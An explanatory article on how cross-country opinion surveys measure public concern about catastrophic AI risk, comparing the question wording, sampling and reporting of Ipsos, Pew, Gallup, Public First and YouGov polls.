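# How international public opinion surveys measure concern about catastrophic AI risk

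## How cross-country surveys of AI opinion work

In an international public opinion survey on artificial intelligence (AI), researchers ask samples of people in several countries the same questions. They can then compare countries and, if they repeat the survey, track changes over time. Governments, polling companies, universities and think tanks run such surveys. Most questions are about everyday matters, such as whether people use AI, whether they trust it and how they expect it to affect their jobs. Far fewer are about catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. To interpret the percentages, a reader has to know who answered and exactly what the pollsters asked.

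### From master questionnaire to published table

A cross-country survey starts with a master questionnaire, often in English, made up of items, which are questions with their answer options. Survey methodologists at the University of Michigan describe this version as a blueprint from which translators produce the others. Careful pollsters test the draft first, for example in cognitive interviews, where a volunteer answers a question and then explains how they understood it and arrived at their answer. Gallup, an American polling company, held 48 such interviews in four countries before its 2026 World Poll (Lau and Nugroho, 2026, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*). Where many people may never have heard of AI, pollsters can also open with an awareness filter, a question that excludes those people from the questions that follow.

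Pew Research Center, an American organization that surveys dozens of countries, tries to give each question the same meaning in every language, which a literal translation may not do (*Questionnaire Design and Translation*, 2021). It sends new questions to linguists, who flag wording that will be hard to translate. Local research firms then translate the questions, and the linguists check the result. Pew reuses the old translations of questions from earlier years because new wording could create the appearance of a change in opinion. The University of Michigan guidelines recommend a team method in which several translators work independently, reviewers go through the drafts with them, and an adjudicator decides when a version is ready for testing.

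The wording of a single phrase can invalidate a comparison between countries. *Cross Cultural Questionnaire Design* (Repke, 2024) describes a European Social Survey item that asked whether immigrants who commit "serious crime" should have to leave the country. Denmark appeared to be the most tolerant country in the data, despite the far right's success in Danish elections. This was because the Danish wording also covered minor offenses such as traffic violations, so Danes were in effect judging a harsher proposal than everyone else.

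The main divide in fieldwork is between probability samples and online panels. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. For face-to-face surveys, Pew's local partners randomly select large districts, then smaller areas within them, and finally city blocks or villages. Interviewers visit addresses from a register or walk a set route and stop at, say, every fifth home. They pick one adult in the household at random and return if that person is out. Telephone surveys get a similar result by dialing random numbers. Gallup surveys by telephone where at least 80% of the population has a phone or where phone surveys are customary, and interviews people in their homes elsewhere.

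An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys on the internet. The polling company invites some of them and can set quotas so that the mix of ages, sexes and regions resembles the country's. This is cheap and quick, but it leaves out people without internet access, and nobody can calculate the chance that a given citizen ends up in the sample. Pew Research Center's *Survey Mode and Sample Design* explains that Pew has decided against volunteer panels for its international work because it doubts that they are representative and there is no established way to check their accuracy across countries. Online surveys can also use probability samples. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2025) draws on a standing panel whose members mostly answer online but are recruited by random sampling of home addresses.

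Most research on AI opinion uses cheaper survey methods. Dreksler, Law and colleagues analyzed a database of English-language survey questions on AI from 2014 to 2023 in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025). About nine in ten of the studies ran online. Only 18% used probability samples, while 43% used online samples without quotas or adjustments.

After fieldwork, pollsters weight the answers. If people over 60 make up 30% of a country's adults but only 15% of the sample, each of their answers counts double (0.30 ÷ 0.15 = 2), and each answer from a younger person counts for about 0.82 (0.70 ÷ 0.85). Weighting corrects imbalances in traits that pollsters can measure and compare with official statistics, such as age, sex and education. It does much less to correct differences they cannot check this way. If the over-60s who join an internet panel like technology more than other over-60s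 do, doubling the weight of their answers also doubles the effect of that difference on the overall result.

Any survey that samples a population has some chance error. With 1,000 interviews, a common number per country, the textbook formula gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031). Weighting and clustered sampling tend to widen it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a margin of 2.9 points for an American poll of 2,140 respondents, where the simple formula would give 2.1. The formula also assumes random selection, so it does not strictly apply to volunteer panels.

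Finally, the pollsters publish tables with the exact wording and the share of people who chose each option. These tables matter more than the press release, because a summary may merge two answer options or leave out a middle option that more people chose than either extreme. Dreksler and colleagues therefore advise readers to check the detailed results.

### Extinction, loss of control and pace

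Survey respondents who say they are concerned about AI may be thinking of human extinction, loss of human control, or something more ordinary, such as a phone that seems to know too much about them. Human extinction has a clear meaning, which is that no people are left alive. Loss of human control means that people can no longer direct, correct or switch off AI systems, and it comes in degrees. A company may lose control of one program for an afternoon, but only a permanent and general loss counts as a catastrophic AI risk.

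People who are concerned about the pace of AI development think that companies are building more powerful systems too quickly, or that governments should make them slow down. This concern is not about any particular harm.

Wanting slower AI development does not necessarily mean fearing catastrophe. A person may want a slowdown to keep a job or protect their private data without ever having thought about extinction. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, lists job losses, privacy violations and loss of control as people's main concerns about AI, and any of them could lead someone to favor a slowdown. In the poll that Labow describes, the pollsters asked about pace, and separately about how important it was for the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and limit environmental harm. The answers to those separate questions show what else people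 care about, but not which concern led them to answer the pace question as they did.

People who tell a survey that AI is moving "too fast" may often have more than one concern in mind, and that answer doesn't record what the concerns are. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted by an Associated Press reporter in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), named job losses, including his own, as his chief concern and pictured driverless trucks running on the highway day and night. He then brought up the *Terminator* films, in which machines turn on humanity.

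Opposing an AI slowdown also doesn't mean that a respondent is unconcerned about catastrophic risk. They may think AI could end humanity but expect a rival country to carry on regardless, or doubt that any government could enforce a slowdown.

### Question formats

Pollsters have six main ways of asking about these concerns. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Format | Invented example | What an answer records |
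|---|---|---|
| Likelihood question | "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction this century: very likely, fairly likely, not very likely or not at all likely?" | A belief about probability |
| List question | "Which two of these are the greatest threats to humanity: climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, AI, hunger?" | Priority among the options on offer |
| Agreement question | "Do you agree or disagree: 'AI could one day escape human control'?" | Acceptance of someone else's statement |
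| Worry question | "How worried are you that people will lose control of AI: very, somewhat, a little or not at all?" | An emotion and its strength |
| Open question | "What, if anything, concerns you about AI? Please answer in your own words." | What comes to mind without help |
| Pace question | "Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed?" | A judgment on speed or, if the item mentions slowing or stopping, a policy preference |

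People's beliefs, emotions and behavior are distinct, and Dreksler and colleagues warn against inferring one from another. In their database, 88% of the questions concerned knowledge and beliefs, 4% emotions and 7% behavior. Salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind or how high people rank it among their concerns, is also distinct, since a person can hold a belief about AI for years without it becoming salient.

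The likelihood question comes closest to measuring belief in catastrophic risk, but the result depends on where the analyst divides the scale. Suppose that of 100 people, 10 answer "very likely", 20 "fairly likely", 40 "not very likely" and 30 "not at all likely". The analyst could accurately report that 10 see extinction as very likely, that 30 see it as likely, or that 70 do not rule it out. The question also does not distinguish people with a settled view from people who had not considered the matter before being asked.

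List questions measure concern about AI relative to other dangers, which a likelihood question cannot do. But if respondents can choose only two dangers, the results miss anyone who finds AI alarming but nuclear war and climate change more so. The choice of options also matters a great deal. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a 2002 experiment in which half the respondents chose whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% picked foreign policy. The other half saw "the war on terrorism" in place of foreign policy, and 52% picked it. Replacing "AI" with "AI that humans cannot control" could change the results just as much. Order matters as well, since people tend to favor options near the top of a list. Pollsters often shuffle the options, which spreads this bias across them but does not remove it.

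An open question doesn't suggest answers, so it is the better test of salience. After the 2008 American presidential election, Pew asked voters which single issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was one of five options, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when the question was open. Similarly, someone who writes about jobs and doesn't mention extinction may still think extinction quite possible. Open questions are also harder to use. Many people skip them, according to Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors*, and researchers have to use their own judgment to sort the replies into themes. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), researchers sorted the fears of 330 Americans and kept uncontrollable AI, AI gaining consciousness and loss of privacy as separate themes, which a coarser scheme could have merged.

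Agreement questions are easy to write, but some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a habit called acquiescence. According to Pew Research Center, it is more common among people with less education or information, and stronger when an interviewer is present. Surveys can counter it by making respondents choose between two opposing statements, or by adding a statement that points the other way. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI by averaging three seven-point items, two in favor of slowing it and one against, with the score on the last reversed. Someone who strongly agrees with all three contradicts themselves and scores 7, 7 and 1. The average of 5 is still on the side of slowing down, so the reversed item corrects only partly for acquiescence, and a single agreement item doesn't correct for it.

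Questions about worry are hard to interpret because how much people worry about an outcome doesn't always match how likely they think it is. People may worry a good deal about something they think improbable because it would be so terrible, or hardly at all about something they expect but feel unable to prevent. People also have mixed feelings, and participants in Gallup's test interviews resisted choosing between "hopeful" and "worried". The survey behind *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked separately about worry over particular outcomes, support for further AI development, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so researchers can see where the three differ.

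Questions about the pace of AI development do not capture the reasons for people's answers, and they usually omit the drawbacks of acting on those answers. Mentioning drawbacks can change the results. In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew that they favored military action in Iraq, but 43% did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Similarly, a question about slowing AI "even if other countries do not" might well draw a different response from one without those words. People who think AI is moving too fast also may not support a law that would halt it.

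### A short chronology

Before 2023, multi-country polls mostly kept to general questions, such as whether AI would help people or harm them. Early examples include the European Commission's surveys from 2017 onward and the World Risk Poll of 2019, and the pollster Ipsos has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Questions about catastrophe appeared instead in national studies, such as the American survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* presents what appears to be the first multi-country government survey on the subject, which the British government commissioned in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. Multi-country polling expanded in 2025, when Ipsos covered 30 countries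 and Pew covered 25. In 2026 Gallup added questions on AI to its World Poll in more than 140 countries, and in June the research firm Public First published a 15-country poll that covered AI alongside inflation, war and climate change, as GZERO Media (2026) reported. Labow's American poll, which included a question on pace, followed in the autumn.

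## What the largest survey series ask about AI

In September 2026, Pew Research Center and Gallup published AI survey results within a week of each other, each from 37 countries. Pew's headline was about job losses and Gallup's was about optimism, but both can be right because the two organizations asked different questions. Neither focused its main AI questions on catastrophic risk, which is typical of the large surveys that pollsters repeat over the years in many countries. The clearest exceptions come from Ipsos, which has asked about "rogue" AI in a yearly survey of predictions and about AI weapons escaping human control in a survey on world affairs.

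### The Ipsos AI Monitor

For the 2026 wave of its AI Monitor, Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April. In most of the core questions, respondents say whether they agree with a statement about "products and services using artificial intelligence". One statement is that such products make them nervous, and another is that they make them excited. Other statements, which Stanford HAI lists with their results since 2022, are that these products have "profoundly changed" the respondent's daily life and that the respondent knows which products use AI. In 2026, on average across the countries, 50% were nervous, 51% were excited and 55% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

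Since "nervous" and "excited" are separate statements, a person can agree with both. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes this overlap as increasingly common. The worldwide averages of 50% and 51% don't prove it, since they would also fit a world where almost everyone agreed with only one of the statements. The regional averages in the New Zealand edition (Ipsos, 2026) are stronger evidence. In the Asia-Pacific region, 64% were excited and 52% nervous, so at least 16% agreed with both (64 + 52 − 100). North America was the most nervous and least excited region, at 65% and 29%. In Europe, 50% were nervous and 39% excited, and in Latin America, 47% were nervous and 56% excited.

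Ipsos plausibly interprets the overlap as mixed feelings. But acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, would also lead people to say they are both nervous and excited. The averages cannot show how much of the overlap comes from each.

The phrase "products and services" is a bigger problem for measuring concern about catastrophic risk, because it directs attention to things people can buy or use now. Someone who is comfortable with a translation app but frightened of what AI may become in 20 years has no obvious way to answer. They might say they are nervous because the sentence includes the word AI, or say they are not because the app doesn't worry them.

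The findings in Ipsos's summary of the 2026 wave also concern everyday matters. Two-thirds (66%) of respondents expect AI products to have a greater effect on their daily lives in the next three to five years, and 54% say such products have already changed their lives. Some 62% of workers say AI has saved them time in the past year, rising to 70% of those on higher incomes. When Ipsos asked whether AI's potential benefits outweigh its environmental costs, 49% agreed and 39% disagreed. And 46% would trust a chatbot less if advertisers influenced its answers. The summary doesn't mention extinction, loss of control or the pace of development, and its closest reference to catastrophic risk is the word "nervous".

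The series is better at tracking general mood. According to Stanford HAI, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks grew in many countries between 2022 and 2025, but it then fell in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2025 and 2026. Ipsos nevertheless says that attitudes have shifted little since a jump between the 2022 and 2023 waves, when ChatGPT appeared.

### Pew's Global Attitudes Survey

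Pew's series is a general survey of world opinion that includes AI alongside subjects such as the economy and views of foreign powers. From January to April 2025, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries, and it surveyed Americans separately. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers three subjects: how much people had heard about AI, how its growing use made them feel, and whom they trusted to regulate it.

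Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Across 25 countries, the medians were 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally both. Each median is the figure for the middle country when all 25 are ranked by that answer, so the three medians can come from different countries and need not add up to 100%.

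Unlike Ipsos, Pew asks people to weigh their concern about AI against their excitement, and the large share who feel both equally complicates any ranking of countries. In the United States, 50% were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. But another 38% of Americans and 61% of South Koreans were equally concerned and excited. Counting everyone who was at least as concerned as excited raises the figures to 88% and 77%, which narrows the gap from 34 points to 11.

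Many respondents had also heard little about AI. A median of 34% had heard or read a lot about it, 47% a little and 14% nothing at all. In Kenya 49% had heard nothing, yet 91% chose one of the three feelings, so at least 40% of Kenyan adults (49 + 91 − 100) reported a feeling about a technology they had never heard of. The same calculation gives at least 38% for Indonesia. These people may have been reacting to the interviewer's words or to their general sense of how new technology turns out. It's hard to see how their answers could express a view on AI escaping human control.

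Awareness of AI was higher in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about it (1 would be a perfect correlation). Awareness also varied with age. In Greece, 68% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. In 18 of the 25 countries, older people were more likely than young adults to be mainly concerned about AI.

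The questions on regulation measure confidence in institutions. A median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust in one's own country ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Poushter and colleagues found that these answers followed people's general opinion of each power, so a low figure is weak evidence of alarm about AI.

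In 2026 Pew also asked about AI's economic effects. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs and economic inequality across 37 countries, along with growing awareness of AI and, in some places, growing concern. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) notes that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones. Americans were the third most pessimistic, with 71% expecting fewer jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

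In the American version of the jobs item, Pew Research Center asks whether, over the next 20 years, AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States, more jobs or not much difference. People can also answer "not sure". The share answering "fewer" rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, while the share answering "more" stayed at 5%. Because the item names a harm and a period, the reader knows what the 71% have in mind, which is less clear when people say they are "concerned". However, job loss is not a catastrophic harm in the sense used here.

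A fair comparison of the two waves would use the same 25 countries in both years. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) for the spring survey includes 12 places that were not in the 2025 AI report, among them Bangladesh, Pakistan, Ghana and Peru. Most of the 12 are middle-income. Lippert's report describes concern about AI as especially widespread in high-income countries, so adding poorer ones could lower the median even if nobody changed their mind.

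Pew has also asked Americans about international competition in AI. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) for a June survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. 12% thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead. Wanting the United States to lead is a reason not to slow down AI development, but a person could want that and still want every country, including their own, to go more slowly.

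### The Gallup World Poll

Gallup's 2026 World Poll has by far the widest reach of these series. Gallup plans to ask about AI in more than 140 countries, in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI products. The results so far cover the first 37. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern overall, with more people feeling positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries, though worry is high in Western countries.

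Gallup introduces AI differently from Pew. It first screens out respondents who are not aware of AI, then explains to the rest what AI is. According to Lau and Nugroho, the definition lists common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and names tools that people in the respondent's country are likely to know. Respondents then answer a series of yes-or-no questions about their feelings, such as whether AI makes them happy, sad or worried.

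Because of the filter, readers should check whether a percentage refers to all adults or only to those who have heard of AI. If half of a country's adults have heard of AI and 60% of those feel happy about it, that is 30% of all adults.

The definition was sensible for a survey that has to work in so many countries, but it means respondents hear about chatbots and image generation shortly before they report their feelings. In Gallup's published description of the items, the closest thing to a measure of concern about catastrophic risk is a "yes" to "worried."

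Gallup's result doesn't contradict Pew's, because the two surveys record mixed feelings differently. In Pew's 2025 survey, no more than three in ten people in any country were mainly excited about AI. But a South African or Indian who feels both happy and worried about AI falls into Pew's middle option, while Gallup records the two feelings as separate answers. Pew's 2026 headline came from a forecast about jobs rather than a feeling, and a person can expect AI to destroy many jobs and still enjoy using it.

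### Help, harm, trust and use

The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, sponsors the World Risk Poll, which has included a question on whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years. Of the general questions in the large survey series, this one may give respondents the most room to express concern about catastrophic risk, because it covers two decades and isn't limited to products or daily life. Someone who expects AI to end humanity within that time would have to answer "mostly harm", but so would someone who expects mass unemployment or worse schools. A person who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of great benefits could reasonably answer "mostly help", and the results would not show their fear of catastrophe.

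Other series are mainly about trust and use. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed people in 47 countries for their 2025 study. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 66% of respondents intentionally use AI regularly. About half don't feel they understand it, though three in five say they can use it effectively. The European Commission's Eurobarometer has asked people in the European Union what they think of robots and AI, especially at work, and whether these technologies need careful management. Agreeing that they do is weak evidence of concern, since ordinary machinery also needs careful management. Edelman, a public relations firm, includes AI in its yearly Trust Barometer, which is mainly about trust in business, government and other institutions.

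Google also funds a yearly survey series. Ipsos (2026) ran the third wave in 21 countries and published it in January. In 20 of those countries, more than half of respondents had used an AI application in the previous year. Respondents also preferred fostering advances through AI to protecting the industries it affects. This preference is weak evidence of public support for rapid development, because the choice, as Ipsos describes it, is between progress and protecting industries, and neither option fits people who want to slow AI down for safety.

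### Why a general feeling cannot identify a fear

In interviews Gallup held before its 2026 poll, one South African participant proudly called ChatGPT the 15th employee of his company. He was uneasy about what AI would do to jobs in his country. He was also afraid, and told the interviewer that "this thing is gonna kill us" because it would know people's weaknesses and personal information.

A respondent with mixed feelings about AI could truthfully agree in the AI Monitor that AI products make him excited and that they make him nervous. From Pew's three options, he would probably choose "equally concerned and excited". In Gallup's final questions, he could say yes to being both happy and worried.

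Now suppose that he has a business partner who shares his pride and his unease about other people's jobs, but has never thought that AI could kill anyone. The partner could give the same answers in all three surveys, so the data would not show which of the two men fears for his life.

The same problem affects trends. If people stopped worrying about their jobs and began to worry about extinction, the share who are "nervous" or "more concerned than excited" would not change. If the share did rise, the reason might be layoffs, deepfakes, electricity bills or a frightening film. Analysts can look for clues in who is worried, such as whether concern is greater among workers in exposed occupations, but this doesn't show what any respondent had in mind.

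### Ipsos's questions about AI escaping control

One Ipsos series asks separately about job losses from AI and disruption from "rogue AI". Each autumn, Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries how likely various events are in the coming year. For the 2025 edition, it surveyed 23,721 adults in 33 countries in October and November 2024. Ipsos' *Predictions 2025 Report* (2024) found that 65% thought it likely that AI would lead to many job losses in their country, and 43% that it would create many jobs. It also found that 35% thought it likely that "rogue AI" would cause significant disruption, the same share as a year earlier.

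The same respondents answered both questions, which covered the same year. If 65% expected AI to cost jobs and 35% expected disruption from rogue AI, at least 30% expected job losses but not disruption from rogue AI. A question about how people feel about AI in general would have grouped many of them with the 35%.

Ipsos lists the rogue AI item under world security, alongside nuclear conflict (49% thought it likely) and a new pandemic (47%). The items on jobs are in the technology chapter, so someone who read only that chapter would miss the one item that touches on loss of control.

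The 35% could either overstate or understate concern about catastrophe. It could overstate it because "significant disruption" is far milder than a catastrophe and may bring to mind ordinary software failures. The report calls the lack of change surprising in a year that saw the CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world. No AI escaped anyone's control in that outage, but if Ipsos's own analysts connect it to the question, some respondents probably do too. The figure could understate concern because the question covers only a single year. Someone who thinks AI could well destroy humanity by 2050 might still think it unlikely to do much harm within a year, and would answer accordingly.

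The trend is also hard to interpret. In the 2023 edition, which covered 24,471 adults in 34 countries, an average of 27% thought a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world that year (World Economic Forum, 2023). The figures were much higher in India, Indonesia and China. A rise from 27% to 35% in a year is large, but the list of countries changed between editions, and the item about "problems" may not be quite the same as the one about "significant disruption".

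Fear for jobs, meanwhile, has kept growing. In the 2026 edition, Ipsos (2025) found that the share of people expecting AI to cause many job losses had risen in 21 of 30 countries, by as much as nine points in Great Britain, Poland and Singapore. The share ranged from 46% in Japan to 76% in Indonesia and Singapore.

The other exception is a poll that Ipsos runs every year in many countries for the Halifax International Security Forum, a conference on defense. In 2023 it added several AI questions and surveyed 23,220 adults in 30 countries that September and October. Ipsos' *Attack of the Drones* (2023) reports that 60% on average were concerned that a defense system run by AI could escape human control and endanger humanity. National figures ranged from 45% in Sweden to 76% in Indonesia, with 64% in the United States. 43% were confident that their own government could protect them or respond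 effectively if this happened.

This is the closest any of these series has come to asking about catastrophic AI risk, since the item mentions both a loss of control and a threat to humanity. The question is still narrow because it concerns weapons, which are frightening whoever controls them. In the same survey, 69% were worried about autonomous weapons such as drones and robots, with no mention of losing control of them. The press release also describes the 60% inconsistently. It first calls these people "concerned" about the threat, then gives the national figures as shares who agree that the threat is "real". These are different claims, because a person can accept that a threat exists without worrying about it.

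More people were worried about familiar harms: 75% about deepfakes spreading disinformation, 74% about AI hacking tools and 73% about surveillance. Fewer were pessimistic when Ipsos asked for a forecast, with 41% expecting AI to become a threat to world peace, 28% expecting it to help nations get along better and 31% expecting no effect.

Within about a year, and largely through the same online platform, Ipsos published figures of 60% for concern about an AI defense system escaping human control and 35% for the likelihood of disruption from rogue AI. The figures could differ without any change in opinion, because the first question described a threat with no deadline, while the second was about whether something would happen by the end of the following year.

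For each survey series that asks about feelings, harm or disruption, the table lists the item closest to catastrophic risk and shows which of the three concerns it mentions.

| Series and wave | Closest item | Extinction | Loss of human control | Pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor, 2026 | AI products and services make me nervous | No | No | No | 50% agree |
| Pew Global Attitudes Survey, 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | No | No | No | Median of 34% |
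| Gallup World Poll, 2026 | Yes or no to feelings such as "worried" | No | No | No | Positive feelings ahead in 34 of 37 countries |
| World Risk Poll | AI will mostly help or mostly harm over 20 years | No | No | No | Varies by wave |
| Ipsos Predictions, 2025 edition | Rogue AI will cause significant disruption next year | No | Yes, by implication | No | 35% likely |
| Ipsos for the Halifax forum, 2023 | AI defense system breaks free and threatens humanity | Partly ("threat to humanity") | Yes, for weapons only | No | 60% concerned |

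## Asking directly about human extinction

Ipsos's question about AI weapons mentions a threat to humanity, but only from defense systems. At least two multi-country surveys have asked about human extinction from AI in general. In September 2026, Public First asked a likelihood question in six countries for the news organization Politico. Between 55% and 65% of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In October 2023, Deltapoll asked an agreement question in nine countries for the British government. Between 40% and 56% of people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

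Questions about how likely extinction is and questions about whether preventing it should be a priority measure different opinions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can sensibly agree that governments should try to reduce it, just as people support tracking asteroids. Someone who thinks extinction is almost certain may see no point in making prevention a priority.

### The Politico poll

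Public First surveyed people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. The American survey covered 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15, 2026, with a reported margin of error of 2.2 points, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The standard formula for a simple random sample gives the same margin, so the reported figure seems not to account for weighting. A month earlier, Public First polled 2,007 adults online in Britain for Politico and weighted the answers by region, social grade, and age and gender in combination (Walkden, *New Polling for POLITICO*, 2026).

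In the September poll, people rated the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity on a scale from "almost certain" through "significant" and "moderate" to very low and none. Across the six countries, 55% to 65% chose one of the top three answers and 22% to 33% chose one of the bottom two, according to Vesti.az, an Azerbaijani news site citing Politico. On average, 12% chose "almost certain" and 25.8% chose "moderate". In France, 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk, and only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to do so, according to *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (Loupia, 2026).

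Among Americans, 17% chose "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The remaining 15% presumably were unsure or gave an answer that the news reports omit.

Americans differed from the others mainly at the top of the scale, where 17% chose "almost certain", compared with 12% across all six countries. If the 12% is a simple average, the other five countries average about 11% ((6 × 12 − 17) ÷ 5), so Americans were about one and a half times as likely to choose that answer. They were no more likely than average to choose "moderate".

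### How the cut-off changes the headline

To report a single figure for people worried about extinction, an editor has to decide which answers count as worried. The table applies three possible cut-offs to the same answers.

| Mildest answer that counts | Americans | Average of six countries | A headline the American figure supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 12% | "One American in six thinks AI is almost certain to destroy humanity" |
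| Significant | 17 + 20 = 37% | 29% to 39% | "Most Americans do not see a significant risk of extinction from AI" |
| Moderate | 17 + 20 + 26 = 63% | 55% to 65% | "Most Americans see a real risk that AI will destroy humanity" |

The news reports do not give the six-country average for the middle row, but it must be between 29% and 39%. The average for the top three answers is between the lowest country's 55% and the highest country's 65%, and subtracting the 25.8% who chose "moderate" gives that range.

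The same poll can therefore be used to claim that about one person in ten expects AI to destroy humanity or that most people see a real risk. The first cut-off is the right one for measuring how many people expect the worst. The third is reasonable for measuring how many take the possibility seriously, since few would ignore even a moderate risk of everyone dying. But it adds the people who chose "moderate", whose opinion is the hardest to interpret and who make up about four in ten of the Americans in the 63% (26 ÷ 63).

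Most news outlets used the third cut-off, and some went further. The Express Tribune's headline refers to a majority who "see risk", which fits the answers. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes respondents' judgment of risk as fear, and Landymore's headline describes it as terror. A person who calls a risk moderate may be frightened by it, but Public First's item did not measure fear.

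The cut-off also affects whether groups appear to differ. With the cut-off at "moderate", 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw a risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. At "almost certain", Landymore reports an even split between the two groups.

### What the answers might mean

The steps on the scale have no numbers attached, so one respondent might call a 2% risk of extinction "moderate" because the outcome is so terrible, while another might use the word for a 30% risk. A cautious person who has never considered the matter may also choose "moderate" because it is in the middle and commits them to little. If there was no step between "moderate" and "very low", as the news reports suggest, people who would have said "low" had to choose one of those two.

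"Almost certain" is ambiguous in another way. It could mean that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or only that it almost certainly *could*. Many people who expect humanity to survive would agree with the second, much weaker claim, so the 17% may include people who hold either belief.

The Express Tribune describes the risk as AI "eventually" destroying humanity and mentions no deadline. Deadlines greatly affect answers to such questions. In an April 2023 YouGov survey of 1,000 American citizens, 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within ten years, and 51% thought it was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years. A respondent thinking of the distant future could call extinction by AI a significant risk without expecting it to affect anyone alive today.

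Other American polls from 2026 used different wordings and got different figures. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, held from May 29 to June 3, in which 27% said that human extinction because of AI was likely. This is between the 17% for "almost certain" and the 37% for "significant" in the Politico poll, roughly as one would expect. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. This wording is easier to agree with, because people can be concerned about a potential threat without thinking it likely.

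Jain's poll also shows that an answer about extinction may reveal little about a person's priorities. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. About 27% thought extinction likely, including 25% who did not name AI and about 2% who did. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). With figures this small, rounding alone could explain the difference.

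### A week of warnings

Public First conducted its survey at an unusual time. According to Landymore, a researcher had quit the AI company Anthropic the week before and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the essay. Public First began its American interviews within days.

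Other polls suggest that opinion was changing at the time. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a survey from September 18 to 21. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also appeared after a series of warnings that week.

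The Politico figures may therefore include a temporary reaction to the news, or the warnings may have given people information that changed their minds for good. A single poll can't separate the two, and the earlier American figures don't help much because the pollsters worded their questions differently. Public First also asked Americans what they thought of AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill everyone. About half thought the leaders believed what they were saying, and 26% thought it was marketing. If that question came before the one about extinction, it could have raised the figures further by reminding people that prominent experts are afraid.

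### YouGov's test of a leading question

In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. The question followed one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another about a six-month pause in some AI development. The pause question quoted an open letter by technology leaders that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity", which perhaps made respondents more likely to say they were concerned. The extinction question also gave them no way to reject the premise that AI could end humanity.

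After criticism in the media and on social media, YouGov ran a new poll of 1,000 adult citizens from April 7 to 11. It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and asked about the pause only after the questions on extinction. YouGov first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause within periods ranging from ten years to a million years, and how much this concerned respondents. For each of nine possible causes, including AI, it then asked how likely the cause was, and asked about concern only if the respondent had not answered "impossible."

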